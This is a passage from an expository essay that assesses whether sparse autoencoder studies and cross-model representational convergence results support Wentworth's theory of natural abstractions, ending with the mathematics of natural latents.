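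New concepts in a larger dictionary do not count against discreteness, because a small dictionary has to leave some concepts out. Feature splitting does not count against it either, if a broad concept divides into definite narrower ones. "Mathematics" can contain "algebra" and "geometry" without any continuum between them, just as Wentworth allows for several definite kinds of snow.

Other changes are harder to reconcile with a natural list. Leask and colleagues found that some entries in larger dictionaries resembled several entries in a smaller one, as if the SAE had combined simpler features. In their example of three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six entries, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one might have nine for the combinations, such as "blue square".

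This happens because the loss function penalises the total strength of the active entries. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length one at right angles, and both have strength 1. The dictionary can reconstruct this perfectly with two separate entries, whose strengths add up to 2, or with a single "blue square" entry that points halfway between the two directions and has a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the composite if the dictionary has room for it, even when colour and shape vary independently in the world.

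Leask and colleagues looked for composites in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries by training a second SAE on its directions. The second SAE rebuilt these directions from 2,304 more basic ones, using about four at a time. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only an entry's list of components picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

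The Einstein result shows that many entries are not basic units, which would be a serious problem for anyone who hoped to find a network's fundamental features. But Einstein was a real person, and a concept can be a good summary of something in the world even if a network builds it from simpler parts. The components also accounted for only about 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguished the entries unexplained.

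Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. They were uncertain whether such a list exists, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

### Missing cases

A dictionary entry can look like a familiar concept and still miss some instances of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied which letter a word begins with, a concept whose correct answers are not in dispute. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found an entry that seemed to represent "starts with S". It responded to most words beginning with S, but not to "short".

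A separate entry for the word "short" was active instead, and it had absorbed the information about the word's first letter. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the one a linear probe had found for "starts with S", but the entry was so strongly active that it contributed about as much along the probe's direction as the main entry normally did. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the entry that lay along the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

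The researchers reproduced absorption in a small artificial system with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when another did, as "short" occurs only when a word starts with S. The entry for the general feature stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific entry represented both. As with the blue square, using one merged entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using two.

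Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem. This matters for natural abstractions because the simplest human concepts tend to form hierarchies, such as oak, tree and plant. Even if a network had a perfectly clean concept of "tree", an SAE trained on it might return an entry for trees other than oaks. The exclusion of oaks would then be an artifact of the SAE and would not be evidence about the network's own concept.

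### Networks that have learned nothing

If SAEs find concepts because a network has learned them, they should find far fewer in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. For one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of a similar size. For another, they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated.

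They sampled 100 entries from each dictionary. A language model explained each entry from examples of text that activated it, then used the explanation to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were very similar, while the control scored near chance. In the smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model.

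Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that text already consists of many sparse features, because any particular word or topic is usually absent. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions, so the sparse structure survives. The second is that random networks make their inputs sparser, and some of the paper's experiments with artificial data suggest this. The paper does not settle which effect matters more.

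Text also comes in discrete pieces. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, even when its weights are random. If an SAE finds one direction for each common word, it has found discrete units that people created when they invented words.

Entries from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while entries from later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. This suggests that the later-layer entries represented something more abstract than individual words. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs find more than a random network contains.

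Their results with random networks therefore undermine the inference that if people can describe most of these entries, the network has learned these concepts. Evidence for learned concepts has to come from features such as the Golden Gate Bridge entry, which covers several words and even images. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the input, so a random network would not simply pass them on.

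### Concepts that form curves

The time-of-day example was artificial, but language models do arrange days and months in circles, and growing evidence suggests that many other concepts lie on curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In April 2026, one research group identified two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can use a small group of entries that together span the space the manifold lies in, much as two axes can describe every point on a circle. Or it can use many entries that each cover a small part of the manifold, as in the time-of-day example.

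The researchers found an inefficient mixture of both in real SAEs. They call this fragmentation dilution, and it explains why people rarely notice a manifold when they look at one entry at a time. They recommend searching for groups of entries that belong together, and treating geometric shapes as well as single directions as the basic units of interpretability.

Work in 2025 also found that an SAE's design affects which concepts it can find. Each design makes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, such as whether all concepts need the same number of dimensions, and whether a flat boundary can separate inputs that have the concept from those that don't. When an assumption was wrong, the SAE missed concepts that another design could find. The researchers then built an SAE that allowed concepts to vary in both ways, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

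Manifolds complicate the discreteness claim without refuting it. Temperature varies continuously, but "temperature" can still be a single concept, separate from "velocity". The theory requires gaps between variables, but each variable can take any number of values. In the time-of-day example, a dictionary that lists eight separate times splits one variable into eight and doesn't show that they belong together. Counting dictionary entries is therefore a poor way to count natural abstractions, even in a network that has learned them perfectly.

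### Whether a better tool would find a definite list

SAEs have also disappointed some of their developers on practical tasks. In 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent well in conditions that differed from the training data, while classifiers based on SAE entries did clearly worse. Attempts to use SAEs to make models forget particular knowledge also failed. A researcher on the team said that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better.

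Another interpretability researcher objected that the probing test could not show this. Even if an SAE had divided the activations perfectly into human concepts, a classifier restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one that used the full activations. The objection is reasonable, because the test measured whether a few SAE entries make a good classifier, which depends on the task as well as the dictionary. Still, a large advantage for ordinary probes suggests that the dictionary lacked the relevant concept or divided it badly.

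By then, some researchers in the same discussion saw SAEs as similar to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups. These tools can give a first impression of what a model represents, but they often put the boundaries in odd places. Many clustering algorithms also return however many groups the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any.

Defenders of abstraction theory can reply, with good reason, that SAEs are a poor instrument and that their errors do not refute the claim that concepts are discrete. Absorption and composite entries follow from the sparsity penalty, so they would occur even in a network whose concepts were perfectly discrete. For example, Chanin and colleagues' artificial system contained exactly four features, and the SAE still misdescribed two of them. But if SAEs are too unreliable to count as evidence against discreteness, their lists of nameable features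 are also weak evidence for it.

The stable features may be the natural ones. In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of the entries in one dictionary reappeared in another. When they compared nine dictionaries, about 35% of entries appeared in only one. If every entry had independently had a 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other eight, only about 1% would have appeared in just one. So some entries reappear consistently while others hardly ever do, and the consistent ones could be candidates for a definite list.

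Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied this difference across many models, layers and types of SAE. For each entry, they estimated how likely a similar one was to appear in an independently trained SAE. Stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. This is the best evidence from SAEs that a network has a core of features independent of the random seed.

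A feature can be stable without being natural. Representing a common feature lowers an SAE's training loss more than representing a rare one, so common features should be more stable even if they are arbitrary. In a collection of web pages, for example, the standard wording of a copyright notice might appear far more often than any mention of snow. Showing that the stable features are the natural ones would require a separate measure of naturalness, such as how many distant parts of the world carry the same information. Without one, the match would not support the theory, because "natural" would just mean "stable".

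Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable entries often reflect a small subspace that reappears from run to run, although each SAE divides it into different directions. They showed in an artificial model that this happens when a true feature occupies several dimensions.

This is the most revealing of the stability results for the discreteness claim. If such a subspace holds one continuous concept, like the time of day, the result is consistent with the theory. But if it holds two concepts, like the velocity and temperature of a gear, the SAEs have found the plane containing them without distinguishing the original quantities from blends of the two. The discreteness claim rules out those blends as concepts, and current SAEs don't settle whether it is right. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that a dictionary can function well without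 containing reproducible features.

### Sparse activations from commutative diagrams

Wentworth's remark in *The Plan* about commutative diagrams, which require two routes to give the same result, suggests a possible link between abstraction theory and sparsity. He does not derive the sparse approximate solutions, but a simple case suggests how a derivation might work.

Suppose a layer receives the sum of two quantities and squares it. If the quantities are 3 and 2, adding and then squaring gives 25, while squaring and then adding gives 13. If they are 3 and 0, both orders give 9. A network whose quantities are nearly always zero could therefore add them and still process each one almost as if it were alone. This is only an illustration, and Wentworth may have had a different mechanism in mind.

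Wentworth's remark explains sparsity after the fact. Elhage and colleagues had shown in 2022 that a small network stores more features when they are rare, and Bricken and colleagues had built their dictionaries on the assumption of sparsity in 2023. Wentworth published his remark at the end of 2025 and called the approximate solutions surprising, so he does not claim that the theory led him to expect sparsity. To derive sparsity from the theory, he would have to state which diagrams a trained network should satisfy and show that training favours the sparse solutions over any others.

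Even a full derivation of sparsity would not show that the underlying concepts are discrete. In the time-of-day example, the dictionary has sixteen entries and at most two need to be active at once, yet the network stores a single continuous angle.

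## Whether networks share features, and why

The most direct prediction of the theory of natural abstractions about trained networks is that they will converge. Researchers can test this by comparing two networks directly, without a correct list of either network's features. The result depends heavily on which of several measures they use.

### How to compare two networks

If researchers train the same network twice from different random starting weights, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, so comparing activation vectors number by number is useless. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the information is in how a vector relates to the other vectors, and those relations can stay the same even when every direction changes.

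One approach is to look for single units in different networks that respond to the same inputs. Yao and Feucht (2024), in *Universality*, a set of class notes, describe the "Rosetta neurons" that another team found in vision models. The team ran many images through two models, calculated the correlation between each unit in one and each unit in the other, and kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's closest matches. Such matches are easy to interpret, but the method misses any concept that a network spreads over many units, as networks with superposition do. The matches also depend on the inputs. In a collection of holiday photographs, a unit for snow might match a unit for ski resorts because the two often appear together.

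Another approach compares how two networks arrange a set of inputs. For each input i, let A(i) be the k inputs whose vectors are closest to it in one network, and let B(i) be the k closest in the other. The nearest-neighbour score is

score = average over all i of (number of inputs in both A(i) and B(i)) / k

Suppose k is 3. For a picture of a dog, one network's nearest neighbours are a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the other's are a wolf, a cat and a horse. They share two out of three, so this picture contributes 0.67 to the average. Identical neighbourhoods give a score of 1, and two unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1) with n inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers collect captioned pictures, give the pictures to one and the captions to the other, and treat each picture and its caption as the same input.

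Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) compare two networks using the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only the closest ones. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the inputs vary most, while RSA usually compares the rank order of the distances in the two networks.

These measures can't show which directions a network uses, because rotating all of its vectors together leaves every distance between them unchanged. If one network stores a gear's velocity and temperature along two directions, and another stores two blends of them along directions rotated by 45 degrees, the two networks will get a perfect score. A high score is therefore no evidence that concepts are discrete.

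Nearest-neighbour scores can also be low when the features are identical. Suppose a vision model and a language model both store a car's pose and make along separate directions, but pose has three times the weight of make in the vision model, and the reverse is true in the language model. For a given car, the vision model's nearest neighbour will tend to be a different make in the same pose, and the language model's will tend to be the same make in a different pose. With k = 1, that car's score is then zero, even though a linear probe could read both properties from both models.

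Finally, researchers can try to translate one network's vectors into the other's. In model stitching, they train a small layer to connect one network's early layers to another network's later layers, then check whether the combined network still works. If it does, the early layers supply information that the later layers can use. But a more flexible connecting layer may do more of the computation itself.

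### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different modalities (types of data, such as images and text), are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

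"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. It grouped the models by performance on a standard collection of visual tasks and measured nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and a k of 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues did not claim to know whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 was noise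 or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend toward simple solutions. The first reason resembles Wentworth's argument that a mind that has to predict many distant things will need the same summary for all of them.

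They also worked through an idealised case, in which a model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs chosen at random. The best solution satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where f(a) is the vector for observation a, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. If rain and umbrellas occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 3. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The pictures of rain and umbrellas will then occur together 20 times as often as chance, and so will the captions, so a model of pictures and a model of captions will arrive at the same table of inner products.

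Real pictures and captions do not correspond in this way, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues also accept that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two models will then align only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did produce higher alignment scores.

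### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity without being more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traced this to width and depth. Wider networks represent each input with more dimensions, and when there are few inputs, even two sets of random vectors with many dimensions seem to share some structure. For CKA, this false similarity grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Deeper networks have more chances of a high score because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600.

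To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, found the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. They set the new zero at the score that shuffled captions exceeded only 5% of the time, and rescaled the real scores so that a perfect match still counted as 1. For example, if that threshold were 0.2, a raw score of 0.4 would become (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.25.

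They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original experiment. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models. Procrustes distance measures how badly one set of vectors fits another after the best possible rotation.

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
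| CKA (linear version) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Size therefore accounted for much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but not for the convergence in neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues also found that the distances between neighbours differed across models. Neighbourhoods can still match because they depend only on which points are closest. If one network places four temperatures at 1, 2, 4 and 8 along a line and another places them at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, each temperature has the same nearest neighbour in both.

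### Broad categories and fine detail

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours too. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, an input's nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it, because nothing closer is available. A vision model and a language model may both match a car with the only other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so they disagree even though both choices are reasonable.

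They therefore repeated the measurement with larger collections, comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Collection | Score with k = 10 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pictures from the web | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of one million and 15 million, so collection size alone does not explain the collapse. When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the score for vision and language stayed stable. They concluded that the models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. The neighbourhood agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was also at this broad level, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%.

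Poor captions explained only part of the low agreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off between 100 and 250 words. Even with the richer captions, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models when measured by RSA. CKA gave a higher figure, 83–92%, because it mostly reflects the few largest directions of variation, where the two kinds of model agree most.

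They also checked Huh and colleagues' prediction that better language models would become more similar to vision models. Among 55 language models, the recent ones did not continue the earlier trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The old trend line predicted their alignment with vision models less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

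The quality of the captions also matters. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models on several sets of captioned pictures. With Wikipedia's short, noisy captions, the correlation between a model's score on a general-knowledge test and its alignment with vision was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people for the purpose, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 when a language model shortened them to a tenth of their length. Performance on mathematics problems was not significantly related to alignment. This makes sense if alignment reflects knowledge about visible things, not general intelligence.

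Herbst and colleagues also found that, on the Wikipedia pictures, the best match between a layer of a vision model and a layer of a language model scored 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538. Better captions raised the score for vision and language above 0.3. This was higher than the score for CLIP, whose picture and text halves were trained to match each other, but well below the score for two models of the same modality. These experiments used 1,024 pictures at a time, so they do not contradict the finding that fine-grained agreement disappears in large collections.

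Broad agreement matters more to abstraction theory than to the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis. Wentworth expects different minds to have the concept "car", but he does not claim that they will all care equally about pose and make. A difference in emphasis is enough to change which items are nearest neighbours, so the collapse of neighbour agreement in large collections is much stronger evidence against a single shared representation than against shared concepts. However, people also have common words for broad categories such as "car", so we would expect agreement on those categories to survive if the models had learned human categories from human data.

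### Matching features between language models

None of these measures compares individual features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) came closer by comparing the latents of SAEs trained on different models. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations on the same text correlated with it most strongly. They then tested whether the paired directions had the same relations to one another in both models. For example, if the direction for "rage" is close to the one for "grief" and far from the one for "Tuesday" in one model, the same should be true of their partners in the other.

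They compared this similarity with the similarity between randomly paired latents, which shows how much to expect when the latents do not correspond. They reported high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models. They also found notable similarity when they looked only at groups of related features, such as those for emotions.

This is more direct evidence for shared features than a nearest-neighbour score, because it begins with latents that respond to the same words. But Lan and colleagues removed many pairs before measuring. They dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common. For the main results, they also dropped cases in which several latents had the same partner. They had good reason to filter, since a feature with no counterpart would otherwise be put in a bad pair. The result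 therefore shows that the features two models share are arranged in similar ways, but we can infer little from it about what proportion of their features they share.

The proportion of features that networks share would be hard to measure with SAEs, since a latent may have no match only because the other SAE divided up the activations differently. The models compared also had to split text into the same tokens, and the main comparisons were within a family, such as between two versions of Google's Gemma. All these models were much more alike than the minds in Wentworth's hypothesis.

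### Translation without a dictionary

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a harder kind of translation, between text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. They trained their translator on a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other, so it never saw the same passage embedded by both.

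The translator passes each model's vectors through a shared space. It is trained to produce vectors indistinguishable from the target model's real ones, to return a vector to where it started when translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. With no pairs to learn from, the translator can succeed only if the two collections of vectors have similar shapes.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192, checking whether the real vector closest to each translation in the target format belonged to the same passage. It did 82–100% of the time, depending on the models, whereas guessing would succeed once in 8,192 tries. A few pairs were easy because three of the models were built on the same base network, BERT, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. But the translator also reached 99% between two models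 built on different base networks, whose untranslated vectors almost never matched.

The success did not always carry over to other kinds of text. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 84% on questions and encyclopaedia passages to 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. The average cosine similarity between the translated vector and the right one barely changed, at 0.83, 0.80 and 0.82. The translations still pointed in roughly the right direction but no longer distinguished one record from another. The models may organise medical details differently, or a translator trained on general text may not have learned how to convert them. Another pair of models still translated medical records perfectly in both directions, so the subject matter alone does not explain the failure.

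These results strongly support the view that text models share a lot of geometry, but Jha and colleagues limited their version of the hypothesis to networks with the same modality and objective. Their translator was nonlinear, so it could turn a straight line in one model into a curve in another. Its success therefore does not show that a concept represented by a direction in one model is also represented by a direction in the other.

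### Different solutions to the same task

Artificial tasks can show whether two networks that both solve a problem perfectly must solve it in the same way. One such task is computing a group operation, which is a rule for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A network could store each hour h at an angle of 30h degrees and add hours by adding angles. It could also use 150h degrees. Adding 3 and 4 would then give 450 + 600 = 1,050 degrees, which is 150 × 7, the angle for 7.

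The two dials place the hours in different orders. The neighbours of 12 are 11 and 1 on the ordinary dial, but 5 and 7 on the other. No hour has a neighbour in common on the two dials, so with k equal to 2 the nearest-neighbour score is zero, even though both networks store the hour and add correctly.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied small networks that learned group operations. Networks trained on the same operation used the same general method but learned different representations, and which of the possible representations each network learned was arbitrary. This is good evidence against strong universality, the claim that networks trained on the same task always learn the same features. It also limits Huh and colleagues' argument from competence, because a task can have several equally good and equally simple solutions.

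This result is weaker evidence against natural abstractions, because the rule for adding hours treats the two dials alike and nothing in the task makes one of them the better summary. In Wentworth's examples, chaos or noise in a physical system leaves only a few quantities intact, but clock arithmetic has no such process to favour one solution. A defender can therefore say that the networks converged on the information and differed in how they encoded it. If so, convergence on a concept does not guarantee that a tool for reading it in one network will work in another.

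### What the networks have in common

Even where networks clearly share concepts, the natural structure of the world is only one possible cause. Most language models learn from text that people put on the internet, and vision models learn mostly from photographs that people took. Many of them also use similar architectures and training objectives. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Networks could become more alike because their designers are copying the same kind of intelligence, even if other kinds are possible.

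The training objective has a large effect. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), separately trained models of different modalities will learn the same representation up to a rotation if both modalities describe one world and the pairs of examples that training treats as related come from the same states of that world. Next-token prediction meets this condition poorly. A text encoder with 109 million parameters and a more suitable objective aligned better with vision than language models 660 times its size did. Capable text models therefore do not all become equally similar to vision.

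*An Ontology of Representations* argues that collecting more data does not provide a neutral sample of the world, because people chose what to measure and built the instruments. Satellite images show regions that someone found interesting, at a resolution someone chose, and medical scans reflect the categories of human medicine. The essay also casts doubt on whether data from every physical scale would form one coherent picture, since the theories physicists use at different scales do not always fit together smoothly. It still accepts that the environment strongly influences what networks learn, and that convergence may hold across many domains that matter to people.

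The argument about instruments is correct, but it doesn't show that the regularities networks find exist only in the dataset. A network that learns to recognise forests from satellite images has found a regularity in the world, even though people chose which forests to photograph. Human selection can, however, determine which of many real regularities the networks find. The data therefore cannot show that a mind with other instruments would find the same ones, as the convergence claim requires.

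*Reality and Practice*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, accepts the evidence of convergence and the mathematics but denies that they support Huh and colleagues' Platonic interpretation. The mathematics compares representations only through the relations between inputs, and the endpoint it identifies is a statistic about what occurs together in the data. Neither requires an ideal reality behind the data. The paper instead proposes a reading based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful compressions whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways. On this reading, human practice, within physical limits, connects pictures with words. Since practice changes, the shared geometry reflects how people currently use categories.

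In the idealised model, rain and umbrellas have similar vectors because they occur together, partly because of physics and partly because of custom. The equation does not separate these causes. If photographs and captions from one country mostly show brides in white, a vision model and a language model trained on them will both link "bride" with "white", and their agreement will look just like their agreement about rain and clouds. The distinction is necessary for abstraction theory, which holds that some summaries are good regardless of anyone's customs. Researchers could test for it by training models on pictures and text from places or periods with different customs and checking which parts of the geometry change.

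Ramidi and Scharp also accept that independently trained systems share a geometry, but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. They consider three other sources for it: the algorithms that produce the vectors, the way human brains process information, and the environments that people live in on Earth. The environmental explanation is the least damaging to Wentworth, because his hypothesis would still be largely right about the minds that matter for alignment if every mind on Earth learned the same concepts from its trees, rivers and animals. If the geometry came from the algorithms, we could learn nothing about the world from it.

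Shuffling the captions rules out only the simplest version of the explanation from algorithms. Gröger and colleagues use it as a correction that breaks the link between pictures and captions but leaves each network's own geometry intact, so the neighbourhood agreement that remains must involve what the pictures and captions are about. The correction can't show whether that content comes from people or from the physical world.

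### Evidence with less human language in it

Defenders of convergence can reply that shared text does not explain agreement between systems that never saw the same text, or any text. The vision models give this reply some support. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and OpenLLaMA learned from text without images, yet they sort pictures and captions into roughly the same broad categories. Vision models agree with each other much more closely. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, pairs from the same family scored about 0.95 on RSA, and pairs from different families scored about 0.82.

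So networks can converge to some extent without sharing a text corpus or learning from captions. But people photograph things they find interesting, usually with the main object near the centre, and then write captions about the same objects, so even a model trained only on images learns from human choices about what to look at. The vision models also share a modality, so their higher agreement could come from the structure of scenes or from the structure of digital images.

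Language and images can be compared more precisely on colour. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred together in small photographs, and derived a second arrangement from language models. Both roughly matched the arrangement that people perceive. This is impressive for the language models, which were trained without images, but it is weaker evidence about minds in general, because cameras record colour in three channels that suit human eyes, and colour words describe what human eyes distinguish. An animal with different receptors might arrange the same surfaces differently.

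Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Kumar and colleagues of thousands of odorous molecules and the words people use for them, such as "citrus" and "woody". Chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions, and a model given only the chemistry could predict the category of description with an accuracy score of about 0.7–0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Human smell categories therefore reflect something about the molecules. But the model learned to predict human descriptions, so the study does not show that a system without human labels would group the molecules the same way.

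Ramidi and Scharp also report a comparison of humans with macaques, which have no captions or internet to learn from. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues used the same 92 pictures of objects to compare human brain activity with recordings from single neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that responds to objects. For each species, they calculated how different the responses to each pair of pictures were, then compared these differences across species. The patterns correlated between about 66 and 141 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which suggests that the two species share a way of organising objects.

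This result is the hardest of these to explain by human language, and it supports Wentworth's claim that the concepts are not unique to people who talk about them. The support is limited, though, because humans and macaques inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor and use them for similar purposes, and because the experimenters chose the pictures. Shared ancestry could therefore produce similar features in the two species, as shared architecture does in two networks.

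A stronger test would use learners that share neither ancestry nor human-selected data. Huh and colleagues point out that a system that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and they restrict their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks. That restriction is sensible, but it excludes many of the systems least like humans. Most of the remaining systems are general models of human text and photographs, where shared data and natural abstractions would lead to much the same result.

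## What natural latents require beyond shared linear features

The mathematics of natural latents gives conditions, based on how a concept relates to separate parts of the world, under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's, whatever the two minds are made of. Comparisons between networks, by contrast, cannot distinguish natural abstractions from the effects of shared data.

### Mediation and redundancy

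Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas. Each model also contains a latent, Λ, a variable that the agent does not observe but uses to explain the observations.

The latent satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

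It satisfies redundancy if each part alone is enough to work it out, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

The conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after an observer has seen X₁. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a conditional entropy of zero means that X₁ determines Λ. Mediation can also hold approximately, with the error measured as a KL divergence. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

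A variable can easily satisfy only one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂. The complete record of the first batch is a mediator, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about that batch from the second. But it is not redundant, since the second batch reveals very little about the exact order of heads and tails in the first. Whether most flips came up heads is nearly redundant, because the majority is usually the same in both batches, but it does not mediate. A first batch with 900 heads suggests more heads in the second than a first batch with 600 does, even though heads are the majority in either case.

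Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the same quantity can be calculated from either part of the system, X₁ or X₂, alone, and the two parts are independent given that quantity.

### Why a natural latent must translate

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To prove the exact version, suppose R is redundant, so an observer can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given a mediator Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of R calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. These are the same value, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. R is therefore constant for any given value of Λ, which means that Λ determines R.

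If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R given Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In Carol's case, the coin's bias has zero mediation error, and the majority result has a redundancy error of about 0.058 bits. The uncertainty about the majority result given the bias is therefore at most about 0.12 bits.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so an agent who knows one can in principle calculate the other.

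Wentworth and Lorell then ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses. They assume that

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂,
- they agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and
- each agent's latent mediates between the two parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice has the guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. If it is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator must determine it. Conversely, suppose she has the guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each is always a mediator. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he chooses, so each part alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. The assumption that her own latent mediates is needed to rule out constants, which are functions of everything but explain nothing.

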